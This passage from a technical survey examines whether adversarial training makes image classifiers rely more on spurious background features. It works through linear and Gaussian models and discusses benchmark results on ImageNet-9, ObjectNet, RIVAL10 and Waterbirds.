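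The argument from Danskin's theorem can fail when several attacks produce the same worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues relied on, in which a gradient step against one of the worst attacks raises the worst-case loss, however small the step. The regression game under an ℓ∞ budget of 1 is a simple example. At the best weights, (0.47, 0), one of the attacker's best options is to leave the background unchanged. A gradient step against that attack gives the background a positive weight, which raises the worst-case loss because (0.47, 0) is the minimum.

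For convex problems like this one, the gap does little harm. Once the background has a positive weight, the attacker starts shifting it, and the next steps push the weight back. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the weights still converge to the minimum, even though some steps go the wrong way. This convergence isn't guaranteed for deep networks. Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected direction that made robustness rise faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But the standard method did better for networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, which are both very common, and they say that current theory can't explain why.

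For linear models, the cycling that Balcan and colleagues found comes mostly from using full best responses. It gives little reason to expect that ordinary adversarial training will miss the equilibrium or avoid its weight on spurious features.

### From linear models to deep networks

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AT-Field* that Balcan and colleagues assume independent features, while a deep classifier's features are related to one another. They add that the direct method needs a convenient formula for the worst attack, which deep networks don't have.

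The Gaussian game shows that the objection about independence is serious. Suppose the body feature has mean 1, a second feature measuring glare has mean 0, and both have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 within each class. Glare alone carries no information about the label, so it counts as non-robust at every budget. But the classifier can use it to estimate how much of the body reading is due to glare. Without an attack the best weights are about (2.78, −2.22), and under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 they are still (1.78, −1.22). The attacker can't make glare useless until ε reaches about 0.44. So when features are correlated, a robust classifier may rely on a feature with |μᵢ| ≤ ε, and the theorem no longer identifies which features get zero weight. The formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*) allows for such correlations, but it assumes normal distributions.

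Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, move beyond linear models to a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial images made of patches. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. Early in training, the growth rate of the network's weight on a feature depends on the feature's strength in each patch, raised to a power and summed over the patches. In their simulation the power is 3, and the robust feature appears in one patch with strength 2, while the non-robust feature appears in fifteen with strength 1. The sums are 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one, so the weight on the non-robust feature grows faster, and under ordinary training that feature dominates.

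Adversarial training starts the same way. The attack grows with the network's response to the weak feature, until it cancels the feature and the weight stops growing. The attack can't cancel the strong feature, because the budget of 1.2 is smaller than the feature's strength of 2, so that weight keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, this change came after about 150 iterations. Until then, the network had near-perfect accuracy on clean inputs but zero accuracy under attack. Li and Li saw similar behaviour in larger networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They measured learning in these experiments with images reconstructed from the internal features of ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

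This makes the linear results a more believable guide to networks, since weak features also lose out to strong ones when training is nonlinear and takes small steps. But "robust" still means strong relative to the budget. By the same growth rule, a lake with a strength of 2 in eight patches would score 8 × 2³ = 64, ahead of both features in the simulation, and it would survive the attack. The proof also assumes that the features are at right angles and that the attacker takes a single gradient step. Li and Li leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks to future work.

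Another difference from the linear game is what the attacker maximizes. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that training replaces the count of mistakes with a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, and show that this removes any guarantee about the robustness of the result. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each under one attack, and gives the same classes 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 under a second. The cross-entropy is higher under the first attack (0.92 against 0.80), so an attacker who maximizes it will choose the first, even though only the second causes a mistake.

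The conflict disappears with two classes, because the attacker can cause an error only by lowering the probability of the true class. It therefore doesn't affect the attacker in the bird examples, but it may affect one facing a classifier with 1,000 classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the conclusion that the two players must optimize different objectives to keep guarantees about classification error. The attacker's gain then no longer equals the model's loss, so results that depend on that equality, such as the uniqueness proof above, may not hold.

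Bhagoji and colleagues tested whether adversarially trained networks reach the best possible performance under attack. For pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, they computed the lowest error that any classifier could have against ℓ2 attacks on the training images. They used 2,000 images per class and matched pairs that an attacker could make identical. The trained networks had higher error than this minimum, and the gap widened as the attack budget grew. Beyond ε = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, training failed to converge. They think this is because the attack brings much of the data close to the boundary. A classifier may have to memorise a finite set of images to reach the minimum on them, so the gap doesn't show how far the networks were from an equilibrium for new images.

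Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation for poor convergence. An adversarial example of one class often ends up close to clean examples of another in the network's internal features. If the two fall in different batches, lowering the loss on one tends to raise it on the other, and they argue that training can then cycle instead of converging. To prevent this, they add to each batch the clean images that most resemble its adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this improved only slightly on the method it builds on. Clean accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.1%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose from 48.3% to 48.6%. The theory is also unconvincing, because lowering the loss on one batch can raise it on another in ordinary training too, and small enough steps can still lower the average loss.

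## Do adversarially trained image classifiers rely more on backgrounds?

If the linear results carry over to photographs, adversarially trained networks should lose more accuracy than ordinary ones when the background stops matching the object. The loss should also grow with the attack budget. In Moayeri and colleagues' simulations, it is larger for ℓ2 training than for ℓ∞ training. They also tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks. Most of the results go in the predicted direction, much more consistently for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the attack itself and how much from the general loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes.

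### The networks

All twenty networks classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Ten are ResNet-18s and ten are ResNet-50s, a larger design from the same family, with one network of each design for each of five ℓ2 budgets and five ℓ∞ budgets. Each design also has a baseline with standard training. The networks come from a public collection that Salman and colleagues released in 2020. The attack took three gradient steps per image, each two thirds of ε long.

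The table gives accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Each row pairs an ℓ2 budget with the ℓ∞ budget that costs about as much accuracy.

| ℓ2 budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 75.8% | None | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| 0.25 | 67.4% | 74.1% | 0.5/255 | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 73.2% | 1/255 | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 70.4% | 2/255 | 59.6% | 69.1% |
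| 3 | 53.1% | 62.8% | 4/255 | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 45.6% | 56.1% | 8/255 | 42.1% | 54.5% |

At the largest ℓ2 budget, the ResNet-50 has lost almost twenty points of accuracy. This complicates every comparison below, because a network that recognises fewer objects will do worse on any new test, whether or not it uses the background. The twenty networks are also not independent trials, because they share their training data and most of their training recipe. There is only one network per setting.

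### Household objects and corrupted photographs

ObjectNet is a set of photographs that paid workers took of common objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, which degrade both the object and the background but preserve the correlation between them.

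Moayeri and colleagues divide each network's accuracy on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ImageNet-C ratio was roughly the same for all networks, but the ObjectNet ratio was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They conclude that adversarial training does extra harm only where spurious correlations no longer hold.

The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence than it looks because ObjectNet also changes core features, such as the outline of a chair when it is laid on its side. Moayeri and colleagues describe the dataset as changing only spurious features. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) found that cropping ObjectNet photographs to the object consistently raised accuracy, so the surroundings do matter. But the networks still did badly after cropping, and many of the photographs were hard even for people.

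Dividing by ImageNet accuracy is also a poor correction. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 networks, including some they adversarially trained themselves with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table shows some of their results, with the ratio of ObjectNet to ImageNet accuracy in brackets. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. ConvNeXt-L is a large, more recent convolutional network.

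| Network | Standard: ImageNet | Standard: ObjectNet | Adversarial: ImageNet | Adversarial: ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 17.9% (0.24) | 66.1% | 9.1% (0.14) |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 19.1% (0.25) | 70.4% | 11.8% (0.17) |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 13.2% (0.17) | 73.4% | 12.7% (0.17) |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 27.1% (0.32) | 78.1% | 17.7% (0.23) |

For the three convolutional networks, adversarial training sharply lowers the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy, as Moayeri and colleagues found. But the ratio also varies a lot among networks with standard training, and it tends to be lower for the less accurate ones. With standard training, VGG-13 scores 69.6% on ImageNet and 10.4% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.15, and VGG-16 scores 71.4% and 12.5%. The adversarially trained ResNet-101 lies between the two on both benchmarks, so it does about as well on ObjectNet as one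 would expect from its ImageNet accuracy alone.

Results for the newer networks are mixed. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L scores 17.7% on ObjectNet, compared with 20.0% for a standard ResNet-152 with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, which suggests a real but modest effect. For ViT-B, adversarial training left the ratio unchanged, but this may be mainly because the baseline was weak, since a ViT-B first trained on a larger dataset reached 27.4% on ObjectNet.

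ImageNet-C doesn't solve the problem either, because adversarial training seems to protect networks against some of its corruptions. In Liu and colleagues' results, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores 15.3 on ImageNet-C (higher is better), while VGG-19 scores only 11.1, although its ImageNet accuracy is six points higher. The ImageNet-C ratio could therefore have stayed steady because a gain from training on noisy-looking images offset a loss from lower accuracy. ObjectNet scores would reflect only the loss, even if the networks used backgrounds no more than before.

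### Noise on the object or on the background

Another way to find out which part of an image a network uses is to damage one part at a time. RIVAL10 is a set of photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, grouped into ten broad classes, with a mask that outlines each object. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, who created it, add random noise either to the background or to the object (the foreground) and record the accuracies a_b and a_f. They define relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS, as

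RFS = (a_b − a_f) / (2·min(ā, 1 − ā))

where ā is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap that is possible at that average. If accuracy is 80% with noise on the background and 60% with noise on the object, the gap is 0.2 out of a possible 0.6, and RFS is 0.33. Without the denominator, a network that resists noise in general would seem indifferent to where the noise is.

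Relative core sensitivity (RCS) applies the same idea to Salient ImageNet-1M, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and marks the core region of each image with a soft mask. RCS uses each network unchanged, whereas for RFS, Moayeri and colleagues first train a new final layer that sorts the network's internal features into the ten broad classes.

Both measures fell as the ℓ2 budget rose, so the networks became less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise elsewhere. Under ℓ∞ training, only RFS fell. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that spurious features have a smaller scale in Salient ImageNet-1M than in RIVAL10. An attacker needs a smaller change to make a background look typical of a wrong class when there are 1,000 classes, some with similar backgrounds, than when there are ten very different ones. The effect of ℓ∞ training would then depend on scale, as in their linear simulations.

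This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known, and nobody measured the scale of the features in either dataset. The two tests also differ in their masks, their images and the retrained final layer, any of which might have affected the results. Even in a linear model, scale alone does not determine which features the model relies on after adversarial training, as the example with independent bill and feet features showed.

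Noise tests may also overstate how much adversarially trained networks rely on backgrounds. Noise hides the fine texture of a bird's plumage but leaves its outline visible. In a frequency analysis, Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely more on coarse patterns, such as shape, than standard ones do. A network that has switched from using plumage to using outline will lose less accuracy when noise covers the bird, so its RFS can fall even though it uses the background no more than before. Replacing the background avoids this problem because it leaves the object intact.

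### Replaced backgrounds

ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and has several test sets of edited images. Mixed-Same puts each object on a background from another image of the same class, while Mixed-Rand uses a background from a random image. Because both sets involve the same kind of cutting and pasting, the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures how much accuracy a network loses when the background no longer indicates the class.

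The gap was larger than for the standard baselines in nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. It almost always grew with the perturbation budget. For the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its Mixed-Same value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

Those two percentages are relative drops, which Moayeri and colleagues report because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. Falls from 90% to 81% and from 60% to 54% are both relative drops of 10%, although the first is nine percentage points and the second is six. The first also nearly doubles the error rate, while the second raises it by 15%. None of these measures is clearly the right one for comparing networks whose accuracy differs so much. But nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks also had larger gaps in percentage points, so the direction of the result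 for ℓ2 training does not depend on using relative drops.

The other test with replaced backgrounds is Waterbirds. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's internal features fixed to preserve its robustness, and trained only a new final layer to separate waterbirds from landbirds. They then compared accuracy on birds with their usual background and on birds with the opposite one. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap than the standard network of the same design.

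Because this test retrains the final layer, it measures how clearly the network's fixed features represent birds and backgrounds, not how much the original ImageNet network used backgrounds for its own decisions. Only about one training image in twenty shows a bird on the opposite background, so the new layer will use the background whenever it is easier to read from the features than the bird is. The result is still relevant in practice because people often reuse a trained network with a new final layer. ImageNet-9 needs no retraining, because a fixed rule translates each network's original predictions into the nine broad classes.

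Moayeri and colleagues repeated the experiments on other network designs. One was the Wide ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with twice the width, which had versions trained at all ten budgets. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, its background gap was 50% larger than that of its standard baseline, and its RFS also fell. But some of its adversarially trained versions had smaller absolute gaps than the baseline, particularly after ℓ∞ training. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that lower accuracy may be part of the reason. They add that their theory can explain a network that ignores a spurious feature, but not one that relies on it less than a standardly trained network does.

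They also compared one ℓ2-trained network with one standard network for each of five other designs (ShuffleNet, MobileNet, VGG, DenseNet and ResNeXt), and report that the results agreed with the main findings. At the budget used, ε = 3, the ℓ2-trained networks' clean accuracy was 10 to 21 points lower, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the others.

### Could lower accuracy explain the gaps?

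Xiao and colleagues, who created ImageNet-9, concluded that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds, as Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) note in *Corner Cases*. If that holds in general, anything that makes a network less accurate, not just adversarial training, could increase its background gap.

Moayeri and colleagues compare adversarially trained networks with standard ones of the same design, which are always more accurate on clean images. They don't make the obvious check of comparing networks with about the same clean accuracy, although the test suite contains suitable pairs. For example, the standard ResNet-18 scores 69.8% on ImageNet, and the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 scores 70.4%.

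Comparing the two norms controls better for accuracy. An ℓ2-trained network and its ℓ∞-trained partner have similar clean accuracy, and the ℓ∞ one is usually slightly worse. If low accuracy alone widened the background gap, the ℓ∞-trained networks should have gaps at least as large. But only half of them had larger gaps than the baselines on ImageNet-9, compared with nine out of ten ℓ2-trained networks, so the kind of attack matters as well as the loss of accuracy. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the effect comes from the game between attacker and model and not just from having a weaker classifier.

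Even so, fully correcting for accuracy might remove part of the effect being measured. In the linear examples, the model relies more on the background partly because the attack makes the core features less useful, and this also lowers clean accuracy. A comparison with networks that are less accurate for an unrelated reason, such as a smaller training set, would help. If their background gaps were equally large, the gaps would not be specific to adversarial training.

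The size of a background effect also depends heavily on the test images. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, resized them and pasted them into scenes from which software had removed the original object. They compared placing each object in its own scene with placing it in a random one. The table shows the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 with the object centred in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

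| Object size (pixels) | Own background | Random background | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 65.9% | 46.6% | 29% |
| 84 × 84 | 56.5% | 28.4% | 50% |
| 56 × 56 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 77% |

Halving the object's width changes the relative drop by far more than the nine-point gap between the two ResNet-50s on ImageNet-9, though the two tests are not directly comparable. A small object has fewer separate core cues, and in the linear game a model needs the background most when core cues are few. A single background gap is therefore not enough to estimate how much adversarial training would matter for, say, photographs of distant birds.

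### A spurious cue that helps under attack

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a spurious feature can make a network more robust. They tinted most images from the first five CIFAR-10 classes red and most from the other five green, and gave the remaining images the opposite tint. In the strongest version, 95% of images had the usual tint for their class, and in the weakest, the tint carried no information about the class.

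They trained ResNet-18s on these images without an attack, then attacked the networks on test images with the same mixture of tints, so the correlation still held. A stronger correlation raised accuracy on clean images and raised it more under attack, where the gap in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlation was up to four times as large. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

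This makes sense because the cue is large. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 brightness levels. Mądry and colleagues' attacks on the same photographs could change each value by only 8 levels. An attack that small can't hide the tint, so the tint is a robust spurious feature, like the water behind a bird. The tint alone can't identify an object, because five classes share each tint, but it makes half of the wrong answers less plausible.

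The experiment contradicts the simple view that spurious correlations make networks vulnerable. Moayeri and colleagues present it as a contrived example of how some spurious features increase vulnerability and others reduce it. It shows that a network under attack benefits from using the tint, which is the incentive assumed in the game. It does not show that adversarial training increases reliance on the tint, because the networks had ordinary training.

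They found the same incentive with real backgrounds. They fine-tuned networks from the main suite on Mixed-Same, where the background indicates the class, and separately on Mixed-Rand, where it doesn't. They then attacked each fine-tuned network on test images from the same dataset, using the norm and budget from its original training. Every network was more accurate on Mixed-Same than on Mixed-Rand, with or without an attack, and the difference was larger under attack in nearly all cases.

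Part of that extra advantage may be a ceiling effect, because accuracy on clean images starts higher and has less room to rise. The result is still consistent with the two-feature game, where using the background lowered the loss under attack as long as the correlation held.

### Later tests

Few researchers have tried to repeat these experiments. Liu and colleagues' ObjectNet scores are useful because they include independently trained networks with newer designs, but they do not isolate the effect of the background. Fatima and colleagues cite the finding but do not retest it. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) re-examine the trade-off and find cases where it does not hold, but they use only synthetic data and leave real images to future work.

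The closest later test is *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024), which kept the object in each ImageNet photograph and used an image generator to paint a new background from a text prompt. Seven networks with standard training averaged 98.3% accuracy on the original photographs, 85.2% with strongly coloured backgrounds and 80.2% with textured ones. Adversarially trained ResNets from the same public collection that Moayeri and colleagues used also lost a lot of accuracy, and the paper concludes that their robustness does not carry over to natural changes of background.

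That doesn't establish that adversarially trained classifiers rely on backgrounds more than standard networks do. Malik and colleagues selected photographs that an ensemble of the same seven standard networks classified correctly, so those networks had an advantage over any others.

Another part of the study used the generator to find backgrounds that fooled a standard ResNet-50, reducing its accuracy from 98.5% to 2.0%. Adversarially trained networks with larger training budgets did better on these images. This does not necessarily contradict Moayeri and colleagues, because the backgrounds were chosen to exploit the weaknesses of one standard network. A network trained against attacks is less likely to share those weaknesses, however much it relies on ordinary backgrounds.

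More recent work on backgrounds mostly concerns networks without adversarial training. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) measures the ImageNet-9 background gap for several current designs. Transformers based on DINOv2, which learns from a very large set of unlabelled images, had larger gaps than networks trained only on ImageNet, but Malik and colleagues found that DINOv2 networks were more robust to their generated backgrounds. Rankings can therefore change from one background test to another, which is a good reason not to rely on a single benchmark for adversarially trained networks either.

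No one seems to have published ImageNet-9, RIVAL10 or Waterbirds results for adversarially trained vision transformers, or for robust versions of CLIP, a widely used model that learns from images and their captions. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four robust networks of newer designs with the judgments of 60 people. The researchers generated images on which two networks confidently disagreed, such as one answering "lion" and the other "golden retriever", and asked people to choose between the two answers.

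Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time. This is a poor measure of their similarity to people, because whenever two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with any given person. Seventeen other robust networks, which weren't used to generate the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust networks evidently still use different features from people, but the test doesn't show whether those features belong to the object or the background.

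The newer networks would allow a cleaner test of background reliance because they lose less accuracy when adversarially trained. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the ResNet-50 in Moayeri and colleagues' suite lost 12 points on ImageNet, while Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L lost six. A larger background gap in such a network would be harder to attribute to a general loss of accuracy.

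## When does adversarial training reduce reliance on spurious features?

Half of the ℓ∞-trained networks tested on ImageNet-9 did not have larger background gaps than the standard ones. According to an older line of work, adversarial training removes unreliable features, meaning those the attacker can easily change. That argument is sound and gives a reason to expect less reliance on spurious features, but it doesn't apply to those that are hard to change, such as a lake behind a bird.

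### Faint features and strong ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, make the argument with a simple task. One strong feature equals the true label 95% of the time and the wrong label otherwise. The other features are faint. If there are 10,000 of them, each might have mean 0.04 in one class and −0.04 in the other, with variance 1. A classifier that averages the faint features is over 99% accurate. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08 can swap the two means, and the same classifier is then right less than 1% of the time. Adversarial training gives the faint features zero weight and follows the strong one, which is 95% accurate with or without the attack. (Balcan and colleagues later proved a similar zero-weight result for other distributions.)

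The proof doesn't depend on which features are core. The strong feature could be the bird's outline, misread 5% of the time, or the background in Waterbirds, which matches the bird in 95% of training images. The table shows what happens in each case when the spurious correlation disappears.

| Spurious features | Averaging classifier: correlation intact | Correlation gone | Adversarially trained: correlation intact | Correlation gone |
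|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faint ones | over 99% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| The strong one | over 99% | over 99% | 95% | 50% |

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in linear classifiers that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. Adversarial training raised test accuracy under attack from 15% to 75%. Ordinary training restricted to the most correlated pixels did even better, so much of the benefit came from discarding weakly correlated pixels.

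In a finite dataset, irrelevant features correlate with the label by chance, and Tsipras and colleagues note that ordinary training uses these features too. Such correlations are almost always weak, typically around 0.01 with 10,000 examples, so an attacker can cancel one with even a small perturbation budget. This may be part of the reason adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered digits in their experiments when the training set was small, and reduced it when the training set was large.

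### Predictive features need not be core

Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features in real photographs carry information about the label. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images scored 63.3% on ordinary test photographs, where guessing would give 10%. When all images from one class were given the same wrong class, so that the visible features consistently indicated the wrong class, the score was still 43.7%.

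In a second experiment, they made training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. They started each one from an unrelated image and adjusted it until that network's internal features matched those of a training photograph. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy under attack. When they used a standard network to make the images, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

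These experiments separate features by robustness. The test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so a faint compression pattern that appears with water would count as a useful feature, as plumage would. In the second experiment, the filter keeps whatever features the robust network uses, including any from the background.

The paper's own theory in fact contains the shift toward spurious features. For two normally distributed classes with covariance Σ and a small ℓ2 budget, it proves that robust training learns the correct class means but replaces the covariance with

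Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where λ falls as the budget grows. In the earlier two-class example, the background was a noisy copy of the body feature, and ordinary training gave weights of (1, 0). Putting Σᵣ into the formula for the classifier with 1/λ = 0.1 gives (0.72, 0.18). Ilyas and colleagues present this blending with the identity matrix as the way a robust model becomes less sensitive to non-robust directions. The direction that suffers most here is the one the classifier needs to cancel out the background.

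### A model that drops exactly the small features

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested the older view with features whose robustness was known in advance. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features partly overlap. Gorton and Lewis had found that adversarial training reduces superposition, and Elimadi proposed that this happens because the network drops its non-robust features and has fewer to store.

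The toy model compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Only 10% to 22% of the features are active at a time, so many can share the same space. Elimadi multiplied 30 features, called robust, by 6.0 and the other 70, called non-robust, by 0.2. Training used an even mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and the attack's ℓ2 budget was a tenth of the average input length.

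At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained model dropped the 70 small features and no others. At the two sparsest settings, the standard model dropped none, so lack of space cannot explain the difference.

The feature sizes make the clean split less surprising. The budget is roughly 1 to 1.4, about five to seven times the largest value a small feature can take, while an active robust feature is usually above 5. There were no features of intermediate size. The model also has no labels, so none of its features is core or spurious. The experiment supports the claim that adversarial training removes features that are small relative to the budget. This reduces reliance on spurious cues when they are small, but it also removes small core features, such as the barring on a bird's feathers.

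### A classifier that already uses the background

Wang and colleagues found another way adversarial training can help, even when the spurious feature is not faint. Their model has one core attribute, which always matches the label, and one spurious attribute, which matches it with probability ζ. In the bird example, ζ = 0.95 means that 95% of training birds have the usual background.

The classifier sees a noisy, normally distributed reading of each attribute. How easily it can tell the attribute's two values apart is the separability, m₁ for the core feature and m₂ for the spurious one:

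m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

For a single reading with variance 1 and means of +μ and −μ, this is μ². The framework comes from *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024), which studied ordinary training.

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage procedure:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the unaltered training data.
2. Shift every training example once, by the full budget, in the direction that most hurts this classifier.
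3. Fit a second classifier to the shifted data.
4. Compare the two on unaltered test data in which the background matches the bird only half the time.

They solve for both classifiers and map the difference in test accuracy, with means from 0.5 to 3 and ε = 0.01. To make the norms comparable, they multiply the ℓ2 budget by the square root of the number of dimensions. When the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is more separable, training with either kind of perturbation reduces accuracy on the balanced test data. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations can increase accuracy when the correlation is moderate, over a broad range of separabilities, or when the correlation is strong but the core feature is more separable. Training with ℓ2 perturbations gives no consistent gain. Experiments on synthetic data agreed with the maps, apart from scattered ℓ2 gains that they attribute to noise.

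At ε = 0.01 the gains are tiny. If both means are 1 and ζ = 0.7, ℓ∞ training adds about 0.03 percentage points. The next table shows balanced test accuracy at much larger budgets (0.2 for ℓ∞ and 0.28 for ℓ2) for the linear classifier that does best under the full attack.

| ζ | Core mean | Spurious mean | Ordinary | ℓ2-trained | ℓ∞-trained | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 83.1% | 82.7% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
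| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 96.4% | 96.2% | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 63.0% | 55.7% | 54.8% | 84.1% |

ℓ∞ training helps mainly where the ordinary classifier uses the background only a little, so the possible gains are small, but the losses can be much larger.

### Why ℓ∞ training can help and ℓ2 training does not

Two effects explain the table, and the first occurs under both norms. Birds on their usual background lie far on the correct side of the decision boundary, and an attack moves them closer to it. Protecting them then matters more in training, and relying on the background helps protect them. This effect alone makes an ℓ2-trained classifier rely more on the background in all three rows.

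An ℓ∞ budget adds a second effect. Every unit of weight gives the attacker the same gain, so training shrinks both weights by similar amounts, and the smaller one loses a larger fraction. In the first two rows, the ordinary classifier gives the background 21% and 35% as much weight as the core feature, so the second effect is stronger and the background loses weight relative to the core feature. In the third row, the background gets 89% as much weight. Because the weights are nearly equal, the second effect almost vanishes and the first is stronger. If both means are 1, the two effects balance at ζ ≈ 0.89.

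At larger ℓ∞ budgets, this agrees with the older view. Across all waterbirds, including those on land, the background feature averages (2ζ − 1)μ₂, which is 0.4 in the first row. Once ε reaches 0.4, the attacker can cancel that average, and the best classifier gives the background zero weight. A cue that is obvious in each photograph can therefore be non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues if it often indicates the wrong class. In the third row, the background averages 1.8 and the core feature averages 1, so the core feature's weight reaches zero first as ε grows.

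Perturbing the data only once is a smaller weakness than it seems. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst attack on any linear classifier with two positive weights moves both readings by the full ε against the label, so recomputing it changes nothing as long as the weights stay positive. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack depends on the weights, as in the regression game, where the first best response at ε = 1 overshot badly. But at ε = 0.01, recomputing the attack makes a negligible difference. Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers with fresh perturbations at every step and got matching results.

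The bigger limitation is that all the experiments use two-dimensional synthetic inputs. The researchers say that separability is hard to measure in real images, but Wang and Wang reported that it is feasible to assess the separability of real features even when they are intertwined. Estimates of separability for birds and backgrounds would allow a direct test of whether ℓ∞ training helps where the theory predicts it should.

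### Do the two accounts conflict?

In the regression game, the model received the body feature without error, so ordinary training gave the background no weight. An attack could only leave that weight at zero or move it away from zero. Wang and colleagues' classifier makes errors on some birds, so it relies on the background even before adversarial training, which can then reduce that reliance.

The regression game behaves the same way once the body reading is noisy. Suppose the score depends on a hidden trait with variance 1, plus the usual small noise. The body reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the trait, and the background reading has a correlation of 0.8. Both readings have variance 1, and their errors are independent. The loss formula in Theorem 1 still applies because all the variables are jointly normal.

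| Training | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.32 | 18% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 31% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 10% |

The ℓ∞ attack lowers both weights by 0.13, and the spurious weight reaches zero at a budget of about 0.84. So most of the apparent conflict comes from the starting point. On the same data, the ℓ∞ attack lowers the spurious share, while the attack in the other norm raises it.

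The accounts disagree in one case, when the background is the better reading (0.9, against 0.8 for the body). Ordinary regression then has a spurious share of 82%, and training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lowers it to 69% because a ridge penalty evens out the weights of correlated features. The background is also the clearer cue in the third row of the classification table, but there ℓ2 training raised reliance on it. The two readings in that row have independent errors within each group of birds, so evening out their weights has no benefit. Real features probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

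### The Wide ResNet exception

How much the standard model relies on spurious features also matters for the Wide ResNets that had smaller background gaps after ℓ∞ training than after standard training. The theory of Moayeri and colleagues cannot predict such a reduction, because in it the standard model already gives spurious features zero weight.

After ordinary training, a real network misclassifies some objects and uses backgrounds. For such a network, the noisy version of the regression game predicts that ℓ∞ training will reduce reliance on the background, provided that the network relies more on the object than on the background.

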